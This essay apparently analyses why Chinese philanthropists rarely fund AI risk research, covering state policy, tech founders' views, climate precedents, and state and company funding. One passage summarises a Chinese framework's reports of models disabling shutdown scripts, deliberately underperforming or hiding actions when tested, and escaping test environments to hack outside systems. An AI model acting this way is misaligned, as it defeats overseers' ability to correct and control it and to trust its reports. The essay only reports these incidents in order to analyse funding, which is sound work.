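Western donors have concentrated on getting Chinese and Western experts to talk to each other. Founders Pledge supported unofficial talks of this kind, and Coefficient Giving wants to do more. In its 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient sought a China specialist fluent in Mandarin to look for ways to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and useful cooperation with the West. The advertisement gives as an example the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from both sides. ChinaTalk wrote in a May notice about the jobs that Coefficient was set to fund more work on the United States, China and AI.

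The specialist's team gave out more than $140 million in 2025, so even a small share for China could make a large difference. But the wording is careful, and supporting Chinese contributions could mean paying for research in Beijing or bringing Chinese researchers to a conference in Singapore.

Foreign funders have reason to be careful, because their money could discredit AI safety in China. If an American foundation started sending millions of dollars to Chinese student groups and think tanks that worry about AI, the Chinese government might see it as an attempt to slow one of the country's most important industries. It could then turn against AI safety as a whole, including the work that Chinese scientists had started themselves. People who make this argument usually want foreigners to stick to scientific exchanges and published evidence, and to let Chinese experts reach their own conclusions.

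The danger is real, but it depends on what the money pays for. An openly declared project at Tsinghua, filed with the police and led by Chinese professors, would be hard to portray as a plot, while a network of campaigners who depend on American grants would be easy to portray as one. The danger also makes Chinese donors more valuable, since a gift from Lei Jun or Ma Huateng would not raise the same suspicion.

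### Officials already talk about loss of control

AI risk is not a taboo subject in China, which is the strongest objection to the political explanation. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

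TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop beyond human prediction and control. The committee calls for work on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The framework also describes specific incidents. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to do so. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems outside it to get a better score. These are standard subjects of AI risk research in Berkeley and London, and a Chinese professor could quote the framework in a grant application.

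Xi himself expressed support for AI safety in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, Chinese regulators had issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour.

Even before that, companies and institutes had reason to think the subject was safe to work on. By early 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association had launched, 17 companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments, and AI safety had appeared in high-level government emergency plans, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. By late 2026, donors had little reason to think the government forbids research on loss of control.

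A donor could still wonder how much the government cares about these risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that people involved in the 2025 framework said officials were thinking about them but had not made up their minds. The framework also covers many risks besides catastrophe, including wrong answers from chatbots, leaks of personal data and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority. Xi asked donors to help fight poverty, whereas the framework only permits them to fund AI risk research.

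### The quarrel over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). TC260 published its new framework the same day, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

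The two statements can be reconciled, because Amodei had also argued that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing had good reason to reject a plan that would hold China back, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI. The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that China's own proposal was a framework led by the United Nations.

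Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing cares more about AI's long-term development than about quickly building the best model, and is willing to slow model releases. This is her interpretation in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, not an official position, but it is consistent with the tighter rules on agents.

Still, the quarrel probably made donors more nervous. Those who read the news that Monday would have seen the government attack "fear-mongering" about AI, and many arguments for AI risk research begin with something frightening. The safest response is to fund the research but avoid alarming language, for example by giving to a university for work on "controllable AI agents", a phrase the government itself uses. Giving to a group that wants to halt the training of more powerful models would put the donor on Amodei's side of a dispute with Beijing, and could lead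 people to ask who was behind the gift.

This rules out some of the work that Western donors pay for. Some of their grantees criticise particular companies, lobby for stricter laws or campaign for a pause, and a donor would have to be very brave to fund a Chinese group that did the same. But most of the work consists of experiments, proofs and tests of models, which Chinese universities already do and publish under their own names. Politics would inconvenience a donor who wanted to fund more of this research, but would not do much to prevent it.

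The timing of large gifts can help show how much politics matters. Western donors began funding AI safety well before their governments took an interest. Chinese officials first described loss of control in an official framework in 2024, and Xi spoke about it only this July. Chinese donors who were waiting for a clear signal from the top leadership have had less than five months to act on his remarks, and a large gift to a university can easily take a year to negotiate. If politics was the main obstacle, the first big Chinese gifts should appear in 2027 or 2028. If none has appeared by then, and officials are still talking about human control, the main obstacle must be the donors themselves or their advisers.

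## Are Chinese donors unpersuaded, or do they lack advisers and grantees?

Both explanations are partly right, but the lack of conviction probably matters more. Several of China's best-known technology founders expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they have talked mostly about the dangers of bias, misuse of data and falling behind. The shortage of grantees is serious among independent groups but much less so in universities, where a worried donor could already choose among about twenty research groups. Good advisers could introduce donors to those groups, but only if the donors were already worried about AI risk.

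### What the founders have said

In a speech in Tianjin on 18 May 2023, Robin Li, a co-founder of the search company Baidu, argued that stagnation was a greater danger to humanity than the uncertainty of innovation, as China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reported. Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* has a fuller version, in which Li calls the failure to invent and progress the biggest threat to humanity. Twelve days after the speech, hundreds of scientists and executives in China and elsewhere signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

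Li was more cautious that June, calling for AI laws and ethical standards and for developers to put risk prevention first (China Daily, 2023). The two speeches are compatible because the June one also recommended experimenting and correcting course. That approach works for biased or unreliable products, but if people lose control of an AI system, they may not get a chance to correct anything. In a January 2026 interview with TIME, Li contrasted China's practical interest in applications with an American "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can (Campbell, 2026). Someone who regards AGI as a distraction has little reason to fund research on its dangers.

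Ma Huateng of Tencent expects AGI. In August 2026 a social media account leaked a speech Ma had given inside the company, and 快科技 (2026) printed what it described as the full text in *马化腾最新发言曝光*. Ma says the world is in a crucial window before AGI fully arrives, and hopes it will bring most people ability, dignity and plenty. He calls AI safety "invisible infrastructure" and compares it to the guardrails on a road. He names biased algorithms, flaws in data, and misuse as risks but does not mention loss of control. He had little political reason to avoid the subject, because Xi Jinping had said that AI should stay under human control only weeks before the text appeared.

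Ma sounded much more alarmed on 11 November, Tencent's 28th anniversary, but about competition. According to TMTPost, he told staff that a wave was already swallowing one hill after another and that Tencent's army had to become a navy.

Tencent's executives talk about safety much as Ma does. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president, spoke at a forum in Jinan on 15 September, the day after the standards committee TC260 published its warning about models that disable their own shutdown. According to China Science Daily (2026), Zhu described walls between sets of training data, a firewall against malicious prompts, and a "sandbox" that limits what an AI agent can do and blocks abnormal actions as they happen. The sandbox would be useful against an agent escaping human control, and researchers in Berkeley work on similar ideas. But Tencent sells these tools, and Zhu presented the sandbox as protection for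 its customers.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has beliefs about AI much closer to those of Western safety donors. He spoke to investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. 姚 could not find the original recording (*这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, 2026), but 李 and 温 report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript's contents.

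Liang thinks AI advances in stages. Models have learned to reason step by step and are now learning to act as agents. Next they must learn continually, as people do. A model that can do this could research and build its own successor, which Liang calls a singularity. Many Western researchers think people might lose control of AI at that point. Liang expects the singularity to be a long, gradual change and described it to investors as a stage on the way to robots that do housework and care for the old, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

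If Liang is right that the change will be gradual, people will have more time to notice and fix problems, so it is reasonable for him to worry less. But gradual change can still go badly, particularly if companies come to depend on systems they don't understand. Liang also said that DeepSeek would probably release even its strongest model openly, because he saw no benefit in keeping it closed. Nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can strip out its safeguards, so a founder who was very worried about biological weapons would surely hesitate to release one.

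Liang is motivated by more than profit. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) stresses his restraint about short-term gains, and Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had begun with great goodwill toward the world. The company charges enough to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, although he believes customers would pay up to twice as much. In 2023 he said that there was probably no business case for basic research, and that he had bought so many chips mainly out of curiosity. He might fund unusual research, but he may well feel that he already gives to the public by releasing good AI models for free.

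Chen Tianqiao is an even better test of whether donors lack conviction, because hardly any of the other explanations apply to him. He founded the online games company Shanda in 1999, was a billionaire by 30 and moved to Singapore in 2010, according to a profile on Shanda's website. He became one of the world's largest private donors to brain science, and gave $115 million to the California Institute of Technology in 2016. He now lives in California, where he could fund many AI safety groups without approval from Chinese officials. Caixin's *Gaming Tycoon Chen Tianqiao on His $1 Billion Bet* (2025) reported that he spent much of each day talking with AI.

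Chen's billion-dollar bet, as Caixin's title calls it, is on building "living" AI. He had the money, freedom and interest in AI to fund risk research, but he chose to develop AI. He is only one donor, and he may also be supporting safety research privately. But his case suggests that some Chinese donors would not fund AI risk research even if China's laws and universities made it easy.

### Scientists and the public

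Chinese donors who wanted to hear about catastrophic risk from an eminent scientist could find one in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three who have spoken about this risk for years.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote about machines that could surpass the human brain and improve themselves. He co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021, and in 2023 he and others signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. He later said it was better to speed up work on defences than to slow AI down. But his academy has produced little safety research, so even a worried scientist with a large laboratory does not necessarily spend its budget on safety.

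Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and the laboratory now has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about the unreliability of neural networks, and at the time he dismissed the danger that someone would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security, so he has some financial interest in the subject.

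The essay covers three scientists who were chosen because they had said so much about safety, so it can't show how common their views are. It also warns that Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party in public, and that some may discuss AI risk partly to look farsighted. But most of the remarks it quotes were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not just meant to reassure foreigners. Chinese donors are therefore unlikely to think that only Americans worry about AI risk.

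Chinese donors face less public pressure to fund AI risk research than American donors do. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The poll was online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still worry about a future catastrophe. But a founder who gives partly to be admired would probably get more credit for funding an AI tutor in a village school than for funding a study of how models deceive their overseers.

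### Distrust of American warnings

The loudest warnings about AI come from American companies that want to restrict China's access to chips, and many Chinese engineers doubt that these companies are sincere. In September 2026 a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in China. Irene Zhang translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026).

Liu is anxious about AI. He expects it to match him within a year at the work he has spent years perfecting, and says he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". But the catastrophe he fears is that a few companies will control the most advanced AI while everyone else has only weak versions. He trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and compares Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. To prevent this, he wants to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone.

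A donor who agreed with Liu would pay for open models and computing power, which many Western safety donors would think made matters worse. A donor can therefore be very worried about AI and still see no point in funding AI risk research. Liu's readers were overwhelmingly supportive, and some dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as alarmism. People who comment on a viral post are not typical of Chinese technologists, let alone billionaires, but state media also covered the post sympathetically.

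Irene Zhang thinks many Chinese observers underestimate how strongly Americans hold these beliefs. Analysts in Beijing look for a commercial or political motive behind them, and often find a plausible one. When Zhang explained Amodei's views at a conference in Seoul to a man who had worked around AI for years, he was baffled because they seemed too simple to be the whole story.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers a less political reason. Sheehan says Americans have long judged each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, and those worried about safety reached their conclusion years ago, while China's leaders take each piece of evidence as it comes. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. If that is true of Western donors too, they were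 persuaded partly by novels that a Chinese businessman of the same age may never have read.

### Do AI fortunes get in the way?

Many of the obvious donors own part of an AI developer. Ma, Li and Liang each run one, and Lei Jun's company, Xiaomi, makes the MiMo models. Zhang Yiming made his fortune from ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao. Research on catastrophic risk could lead to rules that delay their products, and a founder who funded it might have to explain to investors why the company was selling a dangerous product.

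But Western donors also had stakes in AI companies. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn all invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. All four paid for AI safety work, so owning shares in an AI company does not necessarily stop people from funding research on AI's dangers.

The main difference is that these Western donors invested in DeepMind or Anthropic without running them. Several were worried about AI before they invested, and Musk and Tallinn both said they had wanted to keep an eye on what DeepMind was doing. The Chinese founders built their businesses first, so they would have to start worrying about AI when they had the most to lose. The Western donors most like them made their money by running AI companies, and they have been slower to give. The OpenAI Foundation gave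 nothing to AI safety in 2025, by Manifund's count, and Anthropic's founders have yet to give away most of what they have promised.

This conflict of interest cannot explain why founders in other industries have not stepped in. Yu Renrong made his money from camera chips, He Xiangjian from household appliances and Lu Weiding from car parts. None of them has a chatbot business to protect, and none is known to have funded AI risk research at scale.

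Owners of AI companies can also save money by leaving the work to the Americans. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese AI companies see themselves as fast followers. They think American companies are dealing with the hard problems of alignment, and they expect to use the results. Chorzempa admits he is an outlier in thinking that these companies are serious about AGI.

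Relying on Western safety research is sensible up to a point, because Western researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can copy them. But American companies keep some of their best safety work secret, and most of them don't release their strongest models openly, so they have less reason to study what happens when strangers can modify a model. If Chinese models catch up, Chinese developers will also have nobody ahead of them to copy. A donor who expects that could do a lot of good by funding safety research now, since it takes years to train researchers.

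### Effective altruism and the missing advisers

In the West, the effective altruism movement brought donors and researchers together. It teaches people to choose causes by expected benefit, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project costing a few million dollars has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Its expected benefit is 8,000 lives, more than almost any clinic could save with the same money. The probability is usually a guess, so sceptics distrust the result. But people who accept the method can end up funding a cause that sounds absurd to their friends, and they meet others who have made the same calculation.

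People argued at length online in 2023 about whether this could work in China. The argument began when a Chinese writer complained that years of effort by effective altruists had produced no field of AI safety in the country. The writer said Chinese people weren't hostile to the idea of AI risk. Colleagues found it interesting and said they might work on it for a good salary. But altruism put them off, because they thought people who volunteered or gave to charity were naive. The writer advised dropping the movement's language and just hiring people, arguing that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would achieve more than ten foreigners giving speeches in Beijing.

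Other Chinese people disagreed. One, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there who wanted to do good. This person had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety, which drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. Another said that Chinese people were drawn to protecting the human species but not to the movement's stranger interests. Someone else asked the writer for evidence from Chinese sources.

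These are anecdotes, and the writer's were about office workers. Rich people in China plainly do not all despise charity, since Lei Jun gave away 1.3 billion yuan. But many people admire a gift to one's old university and still find it odd to give money to strangers because of a calculation. This may well be true of Chinese founders, but it could also be true of American founders, most of whom have never funded AI safety either.

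Later events support some of the writer's argument, though the writer was too pessimistic in expecting five more years of field-building to produce nothing. Within three years China had a fast-growing field, mainly at universities, where people had jobs. CMLKevin and Sun, whose group runs courses for employees of AI companies, also attract people through their careers. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and credits international meetings such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain with making it respectable. Chinese researchers built a network without much help from effective altruism, but few donors seem to belong to that network.

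The advice donors do get comes largely from people with other interests. Professional advisers such as Bridgespan usually begin with what the client already cares about. A founder who wants to fund ambitious science will meet people like the biologist Shi Yigong and the physicist Pan Jianwei, who help run Tencent's programmes. They are excellent guides to their own fields but have no particular reason to bring up AI risk. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, employed people to look for causes its donors had never considered.

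A willing donor could easily fix the lack of advisers. One or two full-time staff could visit every Chinese group that works on AI risk and write a short list of candidates for funding within a few months. Tencent has recruited reviewers from all over the world for the Xplorer Prize, so it could find an adviser on AI. The lack of advisers explains why a founder might never hear about AI risk from someone they trust, but not why neither Ma nor Liang, who both discuss AGI regularly, has hired one.

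### Why so few grantees appear

Chinese donors have groups they could fund, so their beliefs about AI risk matter. Giving half a million yuan to each of the 20 university groups on Concordia's list would cost 10 million yuan, the threshold for funding at scale. Each grant would pay for a student or two and some computing, and no new organisation would have to register.

The shortage of grantees is worse outside universities, and it tends to perpetuate itself. Suppose a doctoral student in Shanghai wants to set up an independent group to test Chinese AI models for dangerous behaviour. She needs money to hire two engineers, but donors want to see results first, and she can't produce them without the engineers. She takes a job at an AI company instead. A donor who later asks who does this work learns that nobody does, and decides that the field isn't ready.

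In the 2023 argument, the writer mentioned a Chinese group trying to do technical alignment work, funded entirely by its founder. The founder joined the discussion and confirmed that the lack of money was slowing them down. Some Chinese effective altruists had apparently expressed interest in funding the group, and the writer's theory was that each side had assumed the other would get in touch if interested. This is one small case from three years ago, but it shows how a field can lack both funds and grantees even when it has potential donors and a group that needs money.

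Chinese science donors make this problem harder to solve because they prefer researchers with a track record. If the student stayed at her university instead and finished her doctorate in 2031, she might not be eligible for New Cornerstone until 2039. Each year that no one like her wins a grant, younger students see one fewer example of a career in AI risk research.

An AI risk programme would need to judge people by their ideas and a small first project, as Open Philanthropy did with the students who started MATS. Chinese donors could do this. Venture capitalists in Beijing and Shenzhen often back inexperienced founders, and Liang told a reporter in 2024 that recent graduates and doctoral interns had built one of DeepSeek's best-known models.

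A senior scientist who changes subject can also break the loop, as Zhou did in Shanghai with a state-backed laboratory. Such a scientist has the record donors want and can hire young people whom donors would not fund directly, so a donor who dislikes risk could start by funding one.

### The environment as a test case

Environmental protection was once an awkward cause in China too, because it could slow economic growth and foreigners were pressing for it. If private donors had taken it up before the state did, they might do the same for AI risk research.

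Some Chinese businesspeople have found a way to fund grantees who do not yet have much of a record. In 2004 dozens of entrepreneurs founded the Alxa SEE association to fight the spread of the desert in the Alxa region of Inner Mongolia and the dust storms that reached Beijing. Members paid 100,000 yuan a year and elected their leaders. In 2008 SEE set up a foundation, which went on to support many small environmental groups. A similar club for AI risk, with a hundred members paying the same fee, would raise 10 million yuan a year, so it could pass the threshold in its first year without a billionaire.

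SEE's founders had seen the sand in the air over Beijing, and the government was already spending heavily to stop it, so they were not defying the government by taking up the cause. SEE is good evidence that Chinese entrepreneurs can organise around an unglamorous cause and build up a field of small nonprofits, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay to prevent something nobody has experienced.

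Climate change was more like AI risk in that respect, and foreigners paid for much of the early work. The Energy Foundation, an American grantmaker, opened its China programme in 1999 and funded Chinese researchers to work on energy efficiency and cleaner power. It later registered under the Overseas NGO Law with the state planning commission as its sponsor. A foreign foundation can evidently work for decades on a subject that matters to the Chinese government, as long as it helps Chinese institutions with problems they want to solve.

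*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) describes how the Chinese state changed its mind about climate change. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, and Beijing feared that climate commitments would hold back growth. Some Chinese commentators even called climate change a Western plot to keep China poor. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming would affect China. Their report, published in 2006, found that warming was already threatening the country's food supply and ecosystems. President Hu Jintao still insisted in 2007 that developing countries had to put growth first, but by 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan.

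Chan concludes that Beijing will take AI risk seriously when it sees a threat to China, and that foreign demands won't achieve this. The Eco-Business opinion piece *How climate became China’s strategy for survival and security* argues instead that China adopted its climate policy to avoid being cornered, after losing access to critical technologies such as semiconductors exposed its vulnerability. That may help explain recent policy, but the broadest American chip controls date from 2022, long after the turn Chan describes. Chan also notes that a country interested only in energy security would not try so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of.

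Rich donors were slow to follow the state on climate. In 2018, seven years after the five-year plan, all environmental causes together received less than 1 per cent of elite giving. Companies moved faster after Xi pledged in September 2020 that China would become carbon neutral by 2060. Tencent's 2021 pledges covered carbon emissions, and in his leaked speech Ma still listed carbon neutrality among the main fields of its social programme. But Tencent made those pledges during the crackdown, when technology companies had unusually strong reasons to please Beijing.

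The environmental record is mixed. Entrepreneurs acted early against a visible local problem that the government also wanted to solve. On climate, foreign foundations paid for early research, the state changed its position, and Chinese companies gave large sums after Xi had promised carbon neutrality. Xi has said that AI should stay under human control, but he has set no similar target that a company could promise to help meet.

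### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists can measure the damage from climate change, and the 2006 report could cite droughts and harvests in particular provinces. A report on loss of control would have to rely on laboratory tests and on incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, which happened abroad. A serious accident with a Chinese model might persuade donors faster than any report.

Climate policy also made some Chinese companies rich. A maker of solar panels or electric cars gains when the government cuts emissions, so it has a commercial reason to support green causes. There is some money in AI safety, as CMLKevin and Sun hope to show with their audits, but far less than in selling 10 million electric cars a year. Most AI companies are more likely to see strict safety rules as a cost.

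Suspicion of foreign motives has a firmer basis with AI than it had with climate change. The climate plot was a fringe theory, but people who worried about existential risk did help restrict China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a report that traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to several people who had been at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. CSET would not exist without Open Philanthropy.

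This doesn't make the warnings about AI false, and CSET also does a lot of work unrelated to chip controls. But Liang told his investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest bottleneck, and that the company could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. If someone asked him to fund AI risk research, he could reply that the field's leading donor also founded the think tank whose people helped make his chips so hard to get. A Chinese scientist with no connection to those donors would be much better placed to ask him.

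The Chinese state has also taken up AI risk much faster than it took up climate change. Twenty-three years passed between the founding of the UN's climate science panel, in which China took part, and the five-year plan of 2011, whereas Xi spoke about human control of AI less than three years after the Bletchley summit. But if donors are as slow to take up AI risk as they were with the environment, most of them will still be funding something else in the 2030s.

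## Who pays for AI risk research in China instead, and what goes unfunded?

The Chinese state probably pays for most AI risk research in China, through public universities and state-backed laboratories. AI companies pay for a smaller but growing share. Both fund a good deal of laboratory work on how AI models behave, but they offer little to people who want to work outside an institution, and their grants and jobs mostly go to people with academic credentials. Some groups test models without a developer's request, though they need more money and earlier access to the models. Public criticism of AI companies is also scarce, but more because of politics than a lack of money.

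### What Concordia counted

Concordia AI, which released its 2026 report on the field on 14 July, counted 57 papers on "frontier" safety (the safety of the most advanced AI) in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The growth of nearly 60 per cent is only approximate, because each figure covers a single month and conference deadlines can push a month's output up or down. The increase is clearer over a longer period, as Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and 6 a month in the seven months before that.

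For the 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, including papers not yet peer reviewed, though it may have changed its method since. It included only papers on large models or on AI for science, so a study of deception in a small model did not count. It left out AI security, such as protecting a model's files from thieves, but included watermarks for AI-written text and the detection of deepfakes. The count therefore omits some AI risk research and includes some work outside that field.

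Concordia counted a research group as key if one of its members was among the last two or three names, usually the senior researchers who guide a project, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024 and 28 in 2026, 20 of them at universities. EconoTimes reported that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten. At a total of 36 to 57 papers a month, the laboratory's share would be between 40 and 70 papers a year.

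These figures don't measure funding. A doctoral student can ask a commercial chatbot a few hundred dangerous questions for very little money, while training a large model to deceive and then studying it may take hundreds of chips for weeks, yet each project produces one paper. Much of what Western donors fund, such as training courses and shared offices, produces no papers. The rise from 36 to 57 is good evidence that more Chinese scientists are working on the subject, but their funding could have risen by much more than 60 per cent or hardly at all.

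### State money

Leading Chinese universities are public, so the state pays for most of the 20 university groups' salaries and buildings before anyone applies for a grant. This is typical of Chinese AI research. Universities and public institutes are still its backbone, although leading companies and newer laboratories have a concentrated influence, according to the index described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026).

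A professor who needs students and computing can apply to the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the government's main agency for basic research grants. One of its recent calls covers AI for science. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises an analysis of it by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China. Many of the projects use generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and the individual grants are fairly modest. The call shows officials using grants to make AI more useful, but a call about AI for science would not necessarily mention safety. The NSFC has many other calls, so an alignment researcher could well have one of its grants.

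The national major programme on next-generation AI supports larger projects. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. Its leader must have a doctorate or a senior professional title, have been born in 1966 or later, and spend at least six months a year on the work. Leaders have limited freedom to choose their goals, since each project should cover every indicator in the programme guide. Applicants must log in or ask their university to see the guide, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it includes alignment or how much a project receives.

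The programme also normally limits a researcher to two state projects at a time, including those in certain other national programmes. A machine learning professor who already has two projects on faster chips or medical AI could not add a third on loss of control, even if the state offered one. Private money would help because it would not count towards the limit.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, is probably the largest single user of state money for AI risk research. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI. They also tested Chinese and foreign models against it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that they used software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Before then, Chinese researchers had done little work on strategic deception by models. If the laboratory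 paid Concordia for its work, state money has already reached an independent group.

The laboratory's older work is broader. One of its benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another tests models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. A state laboratory can evidently pursue both AI risk research and the government's other aims, so its total budget would be a poor measure of how much it spends on catastrophic risk.

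The state also pays for testing at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that these three members test for some catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. They also test for answers that might harm China's image, and the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The association had no budget or dedicated staff in 2025, according to AI Frontiers, so its launch did not create a new source of grants.

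Officials still give catastrophic risk less attention than other problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state project to develop a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers, among other things. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

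That may be changing. Zhou now chairs a national standards group on AI, and at its first meeting on 31 March 2026 he asked members to anticipate frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the police and the national cybersecurity centre among the employers of the group's vice-chairs. The standards committee's September framework, which includes warnings about models that resist shutdown, could also lead to new grants. But a framework does not come with a research budget, and the next round of funding calls will be better evidence of what the state intends to fund.

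### Who employs the authors

Concordia's 2024 method covered authors, subjects and academic honours, but not the funders that papers acknowledge. The authors' employers are a rougher guide to who pays, since an employer normally pays at least the senior researchers' salaries. Seven examples of work that Concordia highlighted in 2024 show how varied these employers are.

| Subject | Where the authors worked | Who probably paid the salaries |
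|---|---|---|
| Correcting a strong model with a weaker one | Peking University | The state |
| Testing models for power-seeking and self-awareness | Tianjin University | The state |
| A benchmark for dangerous knowledge | Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state |
| Misuse of AI in chemistry | University of Science and Technology of China; Microsoft Research Asia | The state and Microsoft |
| Hidden "backdoors" in AI agents | Peking University; WeChat AI | The state and Tencent |
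| Using images to attack AI models | Tsinghua University; RealAI | The state and a private company |
| Making a model forget what it has learned | ByteDance | ByteDance |

Six of the seven involve a public institution, and four involve a company. Tencent's foundation has no category for AI risk research, but Tencent employees at WeChat AI helped show how an attacker could plant hidden instructions in an agent. Microsoft, an American company, paid for part of the work on chemistry. Some of ByteDance's safety researchers were based in the United States, so Chinese company money did not always pay for research in China.

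The sample is not random, and a professor on a state salary could be using a private gift to pay students. But it suggests that Chinese technology companies will pay for research on risky AI when their own staff do it.

### ByteDance and the other companies

ByteDance made the clearest new commitment of company money in October 2026, when its AI research unit, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment and Preparedness. The department is looking for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised them computing power comparable to that of its main model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). For research that involves training large models, this computing power could be worth far more than the salaries.

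Much of the department's work will be AI risk research. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and unintended behaviour by increasingly independent models, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), which relied on a newspaper account of an internal email. The researchers will also develop ways to monitor and explain what models do. Yicai Global says Seed is the first leading Chinese AI laboratory to set up such a department.

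Other companies' teams seem to be as small as ByteDance's ten people. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of China's main AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on making models more capable, and that companies think slowing development costs too much. CMLKevin and Sun have a reason to stress the shortage, since they hope to supply staff to these companies, but their estimate fits the size of ByteDance's hiring drive.

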